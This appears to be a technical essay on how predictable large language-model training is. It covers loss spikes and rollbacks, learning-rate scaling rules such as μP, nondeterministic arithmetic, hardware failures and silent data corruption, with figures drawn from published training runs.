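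The original run was evidently close to failure at step 199,500, since the next 40 steps nearly always led to a spike. The replay from step 196,000 reached the same step without being close to failure. *K2-Horizon* mentions no change of data or settings between the attempts. If there was none, only rounding or a hardware error could have made the paths differ, and small differences had 3,500 steps to grow after the rollback but only about 40 after a restart. The record of one attempt was therefore a much better guide to the next 40 steps than to the next 3,500, though a single replay from step 196,000 is weak evidence for the longer interval.

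The K2 Team deliberately let the monitor resume from the same checkpoint any number of times, so that an engineer could identify a bad checkpoint from the repeated failures. The engineer then had to decide how far to go back, and the first choice did not always work.

### Ten steps of warning

Developers could avoid some of this waste if they could predict spikes. The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, helps to predict them. It modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. When the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm between 11 and 100 steps earlier had no measurable predictive value.

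Even the late signal is weak, because Phase 1 had only about one spike per 1,000 steps. If the norm were three standard deviations above normal, the chance of a spike at the next step would still be below 1%. The K2 Team also suspects that the rise in the norm is already part of the spike.

Marin, an open project that trains language models, found a more consistent warning sign in a model with 32 billion weights, where unusually large weight updates always came shortly before a loss spike. But limiting the size of these updates made little difference to the spikes.

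### Smaller models on the same data

The K2 Team applied the same detector to its five smaller models.

| Model (weights) | Training steps | Spikes on accepted path | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
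| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

Four of the five models trained stably, but the one with 7 billion weights did not. It trained on the same batches in the same order as the model with 32 billion weights, yet it had almost five times as many spikes. The models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights also shared their batches, and again the smaller one had far more spikes. So neither the data nor size alone can explain the spikes. Anyone predicting each run from the smaller ones would have wrongly expected a stable run at 7 billion weights and then an unstable one at 32 billion.

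The K2 Team says a new way of normalising the network's internal values made training more stable. This may be right, but the 7-billion-parameter model was unstable even with it. The 0.9-billion-parameter model was stable without it, and the flagship did not use it either.

The team also suggests that a constant learning rate lets spikes continue late into training. Its previous model, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes, had 70 billion weights and a learning rate that fell gradually, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. Most of the K2-Horizon models kept their learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining. In each of those runs, between 43% and 67% of spikes came in the first 40%, which is closer to an even spread. The exception was the 0.9-billion model, whose learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, and 91% of its spikes came early.

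This fits the stability-threshold theory, since training stays stable at higher curvature when the learning rate is lower. The flagship's next stage of training also fits. Its learning rate fell to a tenth of the peak and stayed there, and the team needed only three rollbacks in 57,000 steps, none deeper than 1,249 steps. But the data and document length changed at the same time, and the 0.9-billion model differed from the others in more than its learning rate. Training one model twice, with and without the learning-rate decline, would be a much better test.

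### PaLM and OPT-175B

*COPUS* reports roughly 20 loss spikes in the training of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) puts the number in the dozens and describes the remedy. Google's engineers restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. Nor did it recur when they later trained on the skipped batches, so the batches were harmful only in combination with the state of the run at the time.

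Skipping batches worked less well for Chen and colleagues. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, but more spikes followed. One possible reason is that skipping hundreds of batches, as Google did, changes a run's path more than skipping one. The flagship run's rollback to step 196,000 may also have helped by changing its path.

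Molybog and colleagues at Meta saw similar spikes in a model with 546 billion weights. Most subsided within about a dozen steps without any skipping. Their model with 65 billion weights was moderately unstable, and those with 7 and 30 billion never diverged. Larger models were consistently less stable in this series, unlike in the K2 Team's.

Training OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, took more improvisation. Whenever the loss diverged, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints after which the outputs of the final layer had been shrinking. They also tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, and briefly replaced Adam with ordinary gradient descent, but progress soon stalled.

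In small runs with 1.3 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues found that certain parts of a public text collection tended to cause jumps in the gradient, so they left those parts out. The large run diverged anyway. The on-call engineers' logbook ran to 114 pages, according to *OPT-175B*, a web note on the run. The note's sources differ on how long the run lasted, so it estimates that the model was training for only 52% of the time if the run took 63 days, or 59% if it took 56. Divergence accounts for only part of the lost time, because hardware failures also stopped the run many times.

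### Runs that recovered by themselves

Many developers report spikes that needed no rollback. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports several spikes in models that continued training on 304 billion tokens of text and biological data, and the loss always recovered within a few steps. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike also had about the same loss on held-out data, which is better evidence than the training curve alone that the spikes did no lasting harm.

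Some spikes have simple causes in the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated thousands of times. Duplicated documents later caused regular downward spikes, which had no measurable effect on training. The Japanese project *LLM-jp* (2024) trained a model with 13 billion weights without running into any divergence it couldn't fix. Its developers called this fortunate, because they knew no general way to prevent divergence.

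A run that has recovered from many loss spikes may not recover from the next one, as happened with Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. One spike left its loss at a higher level, and skipping the step that caused it didn't help. A different optimiser looked promising at first but then had the same problem. The developers finally normalised the queries and keys in attention, which they had previously thought unnecessary. They kept the existing weights and raised the learning rate gradually from a low value. The modified model caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps, and then did slightly better than before.

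Marin's earlier trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly without this normalisation. A forecast for the 32-billion-parameter model could therefore have drawn on both a smaller and a larger run and still been wrong. The mistake did little harm because someone else had already found the remedy.

Some runs would fail without a remedy for loss spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes models of molecules whose loss did not recover from spikes, however long training continued. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but led to a worse final loss. The developers solved the problem by moving the normalisation layers and lowering Adam's β₂, which gives older gradients less weight.

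### Extra cost or a worse model?

*K2-Horizon* doesn't report the total number of steps lost to rollbacks, but its counts bound it. Each of the flagship's 40 rollbacks discarded more than 250 steps, and the deepest in each of the two phases discarded 4,217 and 3,761. The total is therefore at least 17,000 steps, about 4% of the run. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the total would have been about 164,000 steps, or 36%. The actual total is probably nearer the lower figure, though restarts from the latest checkpoint add some lost steps. Even 4% of this run is enough compute for about 30,000 of the smallest experiments in which Chen and colleagues reproduced harmful spikes, so preventing a few rollbacks could save more compute than a lot of small-scale research uses.

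PaLM seems to have lost less training. The run went back 100 steps twenty times, which adds up to 2,000 steps, plus the steps taken during the spikes.

The spikes seem to have done little to the final loss of the K2-Horizon models. Four of the models, including the 7-billion-parameter one, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the K2 Team divided each model's loss by its own final value, the four curves were nearly the same, even though the 7-billion-parameter model had gone through 43 rollbacks and more than 400 spikes on the accepted path. This method can't rule out a slightly worse final loss for that model, because it makes all the curves end at the same level.

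Large runs have recovered from loss spikes partly because engineers discarded the worst branches of training. A forecaster who wants the final loss of a run that engineers are monitoring doesn't have to predict its spikes, provided the engineers can get past them. An unattended run would be harder to forecast. Published accounts come mostly from runs that produced a usable model, so they probably understate how often spikes ruin a run.

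Long loss spikes can damage a model's abilities. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that such spikes sometimes pushed benchmark scores close to random guessing while a model with about 300 billion weights was being trained. When the model's developers detected a spike, they skipped the weight update and returned the batch to the data for later use. The K2 Team rolled back training after long spikes in its 70-billion-weight model because they sometimes lowered downstream scores, but continued training through short ones.

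Monitoring only the loss can also miss a fall in ability. During the second stage of training, the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights dropped by about 28 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning and by 15 on school mathematics, with no spike or other sign of trouble in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested.

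## Learning rates and other settings at larger scale

Many loss spikes would disappear at a lower learning rate, but training would then make less progress with each step. Developers have to choose the rate before a large run, usually based on small runs. The sceptic doubts that a rate suited to a small model will suit a large one.

### Too low, right and too high

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 610 million weights at six peak learning rates, on 20 tokens per weight. They also varied the schedule, or how the rate changes after the warm-up. The table gives the final loss on held-out text.

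| Peak learning rate | Constant | Falling to a tenth (cosine curve) | Falling to zero (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.707 | 2.714 |
| 0.0005 | 2.711 | 2.634 | 2.633 |
| 0.001 | 2.722 | 2.598 | 2.590 |
| 0.002 | 2.768 | 2.590 | 2.573 |
| 0.004 | 2.850 | 2.604 | 2.571 |
| 0.008 | 3.035 | failed | 2.605 |

For a bowl-shaped loss, a standard bound that Bergsma and colleagues cite explains why the middle rates do best. After t steps, the expected gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss is at most

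(1 − ημ)ᵗ d₀² + ησ²

Here μ is the curvature, d₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and σ² is the variance of the noise that random batches add to the gradient. The first term is the error left over from the starting weights. If μ is 1, a rate of 0.001 removes nearly all of this error in 10,000 steps, while a rate of 0.0001 leaves 37% of it. The second term grows with the rate because larger steps move the weights further in response to noise. If the rate rises above the stability threshold, the steps overshoot and the run may diverge.

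A learning rate that starts high and ends low reduces both terms, which is why the best peak rate in the table is eight times higher when the rate falls to zero than when it stays constant. The best learning rate therefore depends on the whole training recipe, and a developer who copies a rate from a run with a different schedule can easily get it wrong.

### Why wider networks need lower rates

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. Under the standard parametrisation, developers draw the initial weights at a size that suits the width and use one learning rate for every layer. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) explains why the highest usable rate falls as networks widen under this parametrisation.

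Each output logit is a sum over all n units in the last hidden layer. A step of ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in that sum in proportion to its unit's activity. These changes add up, so the logit moves by an amount proportional to ηn, where η is the learning rate. Theory therefore predicted that the highest stable learning rate would fall as 1/n. In practice, the best learning rates fall much more slowly, often roughly as 1/√n.

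Haas and colleagues trace the difference to the loss function. With squared error, huge logits produce huge errors, which produce even larger steps. A language model's loss first turns the logits into probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the gradient stays bounded however large the logits become. The hidden layers then determine the highest stable learning rate, which for ordinary gradient descent falls as 1/√n, where n is the network's width. They confirmed this in simple networks up to 16,384 units wide and in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The best learning rate was often close to the highest stable one.

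With Adam, the hidden layers of a network of width n need a learning rate that falls as 1/n, while the input layer and the learned scales in the normalisation layers can keep the same rate as the width grows. A single rate for the whole network is a compromise between the two. In the language models, the best single rate again fell as about 1/√n, so a network four times as wide needed about half the learning rate. It fell faster when the researchers removed the learned scales.

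### Learning-rate sensitivity

A falling best rate would be easy to live with if a slightly wrong rate did little harm. To measure the harm, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, defined learning-rate sensitivity as

the average over η of min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at rate η, ℓ* is the loss at the best rate, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. They averaged over seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The ℓ₀ caps the penalty for a run that diverges. A model that spread its probability evenly over their 32,101 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4, so if the best loss were 3.4, one complete failure among the seven rates would add 1 to the sensitivity.

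Sensitivity rose with model size, and rose faster when the researchers added layers than when they widened them. Normalising the queries and keys in attention greatly reduced sensitivity, but it still rose with size. A longer warm-up also helped, especially in the larger models. Doubling or halving the number of steps made no meaningful difference.

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict when a training run would diverge. At each learning rate, they fitted a curve to the largest attention logit in models of increasing size. Every run in which this logit passed 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 implied that the logit would also pass 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion weights. They trained that model without the normalisation, and it diverged. Its largest logit was close to the value the curve predicted.

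They found the limit of 10,000 by watching runs fail, so they tested whether a small model could have revealed it. They forced the attention logits in a model with 10 million weights to chosen sizes. The loss got worse when the logits reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention.

With the same method, the researchers found a problem they had not been looking for. Gradients shrank as models grew, until they were about as small as ε, the constant Adam adds to the denominator of its update, and Adam's steps became too short. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion weights. This is better evidence against the sceptic than reproducing a known failure, because the researchers saw the trend in smaller models before they confirmed the problem in a larger one. However, they confirmed it at a learning rate of 0.3, far above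 what developers normally use.

### The fractal edge

Sohl-Dickstein mapped the fractal boundary between settings that train and settings that diverge, using a network with 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 units. He trained it on 272 random examples, with a separate learning rate for each of the two layers. Each pixel in the 4,096 × 4,096 map represented a complete training run of 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps with its own pair of rates, and its colour showed whether the run converged. All the runs in a map started from the same weights.

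He then zoomed in on part of the boundary by a factor of two, about 50 times in a row. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude, until the zoom reached the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The same thing happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches.

A smooth line has a fractal dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the question to transformers, reports that Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. For a map with two settings, the uncertainty exponent that Ly and Gong measured is 2 minus this dimension, by a standard result. At a dimension of 1.55, halving the share of settings whose outcome is in doubt requires specifying the learning rates about 4.7 times more precisely. At 1.98 the factor is about 10¹⁵, so extra precision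 barely reduces the uncertainty near such a boundary.

Even a simple system can have a fractal trainability boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced one by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex. A fractal boundary is therefore not evidence that training is computationally irreducible.

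The boundary between settings that train and settings that fail also matters little to a developer who stays away from it. Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the boundary, though he notes that the best settings are typically near it. In Bergsma and colleagues' cosine runs, the best learning rate was a quarter of the one that failed. Halving the best rate raised the loss by only 0.008, about the difference that Kim and colleagues found a new seed typically makes. Most developers would accept that increase for a wider safety margin.

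In the same experiment, at a peak learning rate of 0.008, closer to the point where training becomes unstable, the cosine run failed but the constant run did not. The two runs shared a seed and a warm-up, and the constant run's rate was never lower than the cosine run's. Assuming that a higher rate is always more dangerous would therefore have given the wrong prediction for this pair. Jordan found that high rates can also make the results of successful runs vary more, which is another reason to keep the rate some way below the level at which runs start to fail.

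### Maximal update parametrisation

The best reply to the sceptic is that good settings move in a predictable way as networks grow. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out a way to hold them still, called maximal update parametrisation or μP, and used it in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) to carry settings from small models to large ones. For Adam, its central rule is that the learning rate of the hidden layers falls in proportion to width:

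η = η₀ · n₀/n

where η₀ is the best rate for a small network of width n₀. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096.

A hidden unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum's typical size grows only as √n. Scaling the initial weights by 1/√n keeps that size the same at every width.

Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers the loss. This direction depends on the input that the weight multiplies, so the changes to a unit's n weights tend to push its weighted sum the same way, and together they move it by an amount proportional to ηn. Making η proportional to 1/n keeps this movement the same at every width, so wide layers neither become unstable nor stop learning. The input layer keeps its learning rate because its number of inputs doesn't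 grow as the network widens. The output layer starts with smaller weights.

Bergsma and colleagues' experiment is a small test of the rule. Their best base rate on a proxy model was 0.016, which the rule converted to 0.002 for a model eight times as wide. This was the best of the six rates they tried for both schedules that fell to a tenth of the peak. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the original researchers validated transfer in transformers with up to 6.7 billion weights, and that *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) examined it in models with up to 10 billion. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that it works for networks whose layers only add and multiply, which are simpler than those used in practice. *LpWM* (2026) applied the rule to models that predict how an environment will change, and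 found that rates transferred across widths with occasional exceptions.

### Where transfer breaks

The rule concerns width, but developers usually add layers too. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so deeper networks add more outputs. One extension of μP divides each layer's output by m^α, where m is how many times deeper the large network is. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that nobody seems to dispute that settings transfer across depth when α is 1, although the layers may then learn less varied features. Researchers still disagree about other values. The paper also found no transfer in nGPT, a standard design that normalises its weights, without changes to how the settings scale.

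Weight decay can also interfere with learning-rate transfer. Developers usually multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so the weights are roughly an average of the updates from the last 1/(ηλ) steps. If μP cuts η to an eighth and λ stays the same, this average covers eight times as many steps. Bergsma and colleagues describe correcting this by raising λ by the same factor, which is eight in this case. Recent work suggests that without some such adjustment, transfer holds mainly early in training.

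The best peak learning rate also depends on the length of training. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, longer training lowered the best peak rate a lot under a constant schedule, somewhat if the rate decayed to a tenth of its peak, and hardly at all if it decayed to zero. Smaller batches also favoured lower rates, and again the effect was weakest with decay to zero. Both changes make gradient noise more important, and decay to zero already removes much of that noise. A developer can therefore make the best peak rate easier to forecast by decaying the rate to zero.

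Other optimisers may behave differently. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best learning rate for Muon, which some developers use in place of Adam for most weights, shifted noticeably with network width. The shift did little harm at the widths tested because the loss was not very sensitive to the learning rate.

### Fitting a law instead

Researchers can also skip the theory and fit a formula to small runs, as they do for the loss. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion weights at seven constant rates, on about 120 billion tokens each. For each size and length of training, they fitted a parabola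 to the loss against the logarithm of the rate and took its lowest point. The best rate followed

η ∝ N^−0.22 D^−0.35

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%.

They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, using either this law or an extended version of μP tuned on a model with 2 billion weights. The models trained with the fitted law scored higher on tests of knowledge in English and Chinese. After a final stage with a falling learning rate, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the law and 42.2% with μP in English, and 42.8% and 40.6% in Chinese. These gaps could be partly due to the seed, but the law's advantage was consistent over training at both sizes.

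Zhou and colleagues think modern designs have removed part of the need for μP. With normalised queries and keys, the attention logits in their standard networks didn't blow up as width increased, but they did when the researchers removed the normalisation. Tuning a separate learning rate for each kind of layer also brought no significant gain over one well-chosen rate.

Their law applies to constant learning rates, which Bergsma and colleagues found to be the most sensitive to the length of training, so the exponent for D would probably be smaller with another schedule. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test how far beyond 12 billion weights the law holds.

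### How the K2 Team chose its settings

The models in *K2-Horizon* are much larger. The K2 Team tried a range of learning rates on small models, keeping the number of tokens per weight fixed, and found that the best rate fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of weights active for each token. The last column below shows the result of applying this rule to the smallest model's rate.

| Model (weights) | Active weights (billions) | Peak learning rate | Smallest model's rate scaled by 1/√N |
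|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.88 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 3.7 billion | 3.8 | 0.0004 | 0.00039 |
| 36 billion | 4.7 | 0.0004 | 0.00035 |
| 7 billion | 6.9 | 0.0003 | 0.00028 |
| 375 billion | 23.6 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| 32 billion | 32.2 | 0.00015 | 0.00013 |

The close match shows only that the team followed its rule. Testing whether those rates were the best would take several runs of each large model at different rates.

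If data grows in step with model size, the two exponents in Zhou and colleagues' law add up to −0.57, close to the K2 Team's −0.5. But four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and when the amount of data is fixed, only the law's exponent for model size applies, which is −0.22. Going from 3.7 to 32 billion weights, the law would lower the learning rate by a factor of 1.6, whereas the K2 Team lowered it by a factor of 2.7. Two sensible rules fitted to small runs can therefore disagree by a factor of about 1.7 at larger scale. This doesn't show that the K2 Team was wrong, because the law comes from much shorter runs of a different kind of model.

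Using active weights in the rule assumes that extra experts don't change the best learning rate. The K2 Team tested this on six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two active for each token. The best rates lay between 0.003 and 0.01 with no clear trend, and the model with 128 experts did best at the same rate as one with no experts. The results were noisy, and the batch size and length of training also varied.

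The evidence for the flagship's batch size was weaker. The team had planned batches of 67 million tokens. It scaled this down for three small models and compared each batch size with one half as large, using the best of nine learning rates for each. The smaller batches lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text, the loss fell by 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models and rose by 0.1% for the third. Kim and colleagues found that the loss varies by about 0.2% between seeds, so only the 1.1% difference is clearly larger than noise. The team halved the flagship's batch to 34 million tokens.

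### Does the usable range narrow?

Larger models seem to lose more from a learning rate that is wrong by a given factor, which means that the range of good rates narrows as well as moves. Rising sensitivity alone doesn't show this, because Wortsman and colleagues averaged over the same rates at every size, so sensitivity could rise simply because the best rate moved towards one end of the tested rates. But when they used a simple form of μP, the best rate stayed in place and sensitivity was no lower.

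Sensitivity to the learning rate matters to a developer who has to forecast the best rate, because the forecast may be wrong by a factor of two. As Wortsman and colleagues remark, sensitivity is unimportant in practice if the best rate doesn't change, provided the developer knows that rate. For the model with 610 million weights, a rate half as high as the best would have raised the loss very little. The increase is probably greater for a model hundreds of times larger, though nobody has published the repeated runs that would measure it. When a developer is unsure, the lower rate is the safer choice. In the cosine runs, a rate four times too low raised the loss by 0.044, and a rate four times too high produced no usable model.

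## Hardware faults and arithmetic that does not repeat

Even with good settings, a training run uses thousands of processors, and some will break down and stop the job. Others may produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Healthy processors can also give slightly different results when they run the same program twice, because they may add numbers in a different order. This is called numerical nondeterminism. No theory of how networks learn covers these problems, so they seem to support scepticism about predicting training. How strongly they support it depends on whether they change the finished model's loss and abilities or only its exact weights.

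### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers round the result of every floating-point operation. In the 32-bit format FP32, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000, and (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Both results are correct under the format's rounding rules.

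Every training step involves many long sums. A logit is a sum over thousands of units, and the gradient is a sum over millions of tokens. A small GPU program called a kernel splits such a sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the partial sums. Some kernels combine the partial sums in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. Others always use the same order for inputs of the same shape, but split the sum differently if the batch size changes. Two kernels for the same operation can also round differently. Some software times several kernels at the start of a job and picks the fastest, so two identical jobs may use different kernels.

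Rounding differences usually affect only the last few digits. But Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit at the start of training leads to a different network, so rounding alone could make two runs with the same seed diverge.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

In *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, Li, Fan and Li (2026) tested two new versions of the Muon optimiser, Muon-NSR and Muon-VS. They trained four language models with each version, then repeated all eight runs with the same recipe and the same nominal seed. The table gives the final loss on held-out text.

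| Model (weights) | Muon-NSR, first run | Muon-NSR, repeat | Muon-VS, first run | Muon-VS, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (125 million) | 2.9508 | 2.9502 | 2.9543 | 2.9550 |
| Llama (210 million) | 3.0320 | 3.0328 | 3.0338 | 3.0328 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 2.7404 | 2.7393 | 2.7418 | 2.7417 |
| Llama (720 million) | 2.7916 | 2.7945 | 2.7929 | 2.7927 |

The gap between a run and its repeat ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0029. Rounding order is probably the cause, although anything else that the seed doesn't fix would have the same effect.

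Together, the eight pairs imply a standard deviation of about 0.0009, roughly a tenth of what Kim and colleagues measured between different seeds. The two setups differ in many ways, including the amount of data, so this comparison does not show that fixing the seed removes nine-tenths of the noise. If Summers and Dinneen's result applies to Li and colleagues' setup, varying the seed would have produced a spread only slightly wider than the one in the table.

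These small gaps can change an experiment's conclusion. At 720 million weights, Muon-NSR beat Muon-VS by 0.0013 in the first runs and lost by 0.0018 in the repeats. A researcher would need about seven runs of each to establish a lead of 0.0013, according to the earlier formula for the noise floor. The finding that both new versions improve on ordinary Muon is much more reliable, because every repeat beat ordinary Muon by at least 0.005.

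### The price of repeatability

Engineers can make training repeat exactly if they give up some speed. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on a single server. The engineers fix the order of the data, switch off the optimisations in flash attention (a fast way of computing attention), and force Nvidia's cuDNN library to use deterministic algorithms. They also disable the library's auto-tuner, which would otherwise choose among kernels. Meta uses this mode to look for faulty servers.

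How much speed a developer loses depends on the hardware and on how well the deterministic kernels are written. The slowdown can't always be prohibitive, since ByteDance relies on repeatability in production. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that after changing the training code, engineers sometimes go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit, which is useful only if the arithmetic doesn't vary by itself.

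Repeating a run exactly also requires keeping the same hardware layout. If a job resumes on fewer GPUs, it has to divide the same sums differently, which may change the rounding.

### Two programs with the same weights

Rounding can do more damage in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program, built for speed, and calculate the gradients with another. Both programs hold the same weights, but they use different kernels and batch sizes, and sometimes different number formats. As a result, they give slightly different probabilities to the same token, and training in effect adjusts one model using attempts generated by a slightly different one.

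The standard correction gives more weight to tokens that the training program considers more likely than the generating program did. For token t, the ratio is

rₜ = p_train(t) / p_gen(t)

and the ratio for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Suppose that an attempt is 1,000 tokens long and each ratio is off by 1%. If the errors point in random directions they mostly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If they all point the same way, it is off by a factor of about 21,000.

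Leaving out the correction biases the gradient. Applying it in full can make the gradient very noisy, because a few attempts with enormous ratios dominate it. Either problem can make the model worse, and the worse model then generates the next round of attempts, so errors in reinforcement learning can compound until the run collapses. Pretraining does not have this feedback loop, because its text stays the same however badly the model is doing. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable, since a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change its probability a lot.

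Developers can cap the ratios, which reduces noise but adds some bias. They can also use the same number format in both programs, along with kernels whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch size. This removes the mismatch itself but may slow generation.

A forecast therefore has to account for the software, because settings that worked with one generation program may fail with another even if the learning algorithm stays the same. Forecasters can find the mismatch without a full training run by running both programs on the same text and comparing their probabilities, which takes very little compute.

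### Failures that stop the job

Hardware breakdowns are much easier to notice. If each of N similar parts fails on average once every m hours, the cluster has a failure about every m/N hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if network links last five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, a cluster with 100,000 links has a link failure roughly every 26 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar figure for GPUs, about one failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000.

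Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, of which 419 were unexpected. Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), faulty GPUs accounted for 30.1% and their high-bandwidth memory for 17.2%. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time training because software handled most of the recoveries.

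Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Llama 3 had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, so the rate has fallen by around 40%. Memory is now the leading cause, at 22.9%. Faulty GPU calculation, previously the leading cause, has dropped to 7.4%, partly because Meta aggressively removes GPUs that malfunction. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

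ByteDance did about as well. Wan and colleagues report that it trained a model with more than 70 billion weights on 9,600 GPUs for three months and lost only about 3% of that time. Across all of ByteDance's language-model jobs in a three-month period, the most common incidents were errors reported by the GPU software CUDA, at 36%. Another 17% were restarts that engineers made to change the code or data.

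A large cluster's failure rate is hard to predict from that of a smaller one. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's average time to failure as 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for the larger Llama 3 job. If failures grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 job would have failed every half hour, about five times as often as it did. Scaling up from Meta's 32,000-GPU job in the same way predicts a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues put the real figure at 18 minutes, which means failures were nearly three times as frequent as predicted. These jobs differed in more than their size, but a developer planning a bigger cluster would face the same difficulty.

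A cluster that fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to recover trains for only eight minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time. To reduce this loss, Meta divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, and each group holds a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. This cuts the time lost per failure to three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

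Continuing to train while a group of GPUs is missing also lets hardware failures affect what the model learns. Each step uses less data during the outage, so the timing of breakdowns affects how the weights change during training. In tests on 256 GPUs, this made training somewhat more variable but had no significant effect on the quality of the final model. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the amount of data smoothed out the variation. A developer using this method could probably forecast the final loss without forecasting breakdowns, though breakdowns do affect when training will finish.

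### Training on faulty machines

Silent data corruption doesn't stop the job, so nobody knows exactly how common it is. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These counts can include only the cases engineers noticed.

The most direct evidence on how silent data corruption affects training comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 servers that had failed its tests by producing wrong results. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. They used a compiler to fix the order of every operation and confirmed that any two healthy servers gave identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore had to come from the fault.

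The researchers first looked at errors in single parts of the network. After each part, they overwrote the faulty server's results with the correct ones, so that no error could affect the next measurement. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward calculation of attention. Errors were usually rare and came in bursts, but they could be very large. At one server's worst moment, the wrong values were off by an average of more than 100 times the size of the correct ones.

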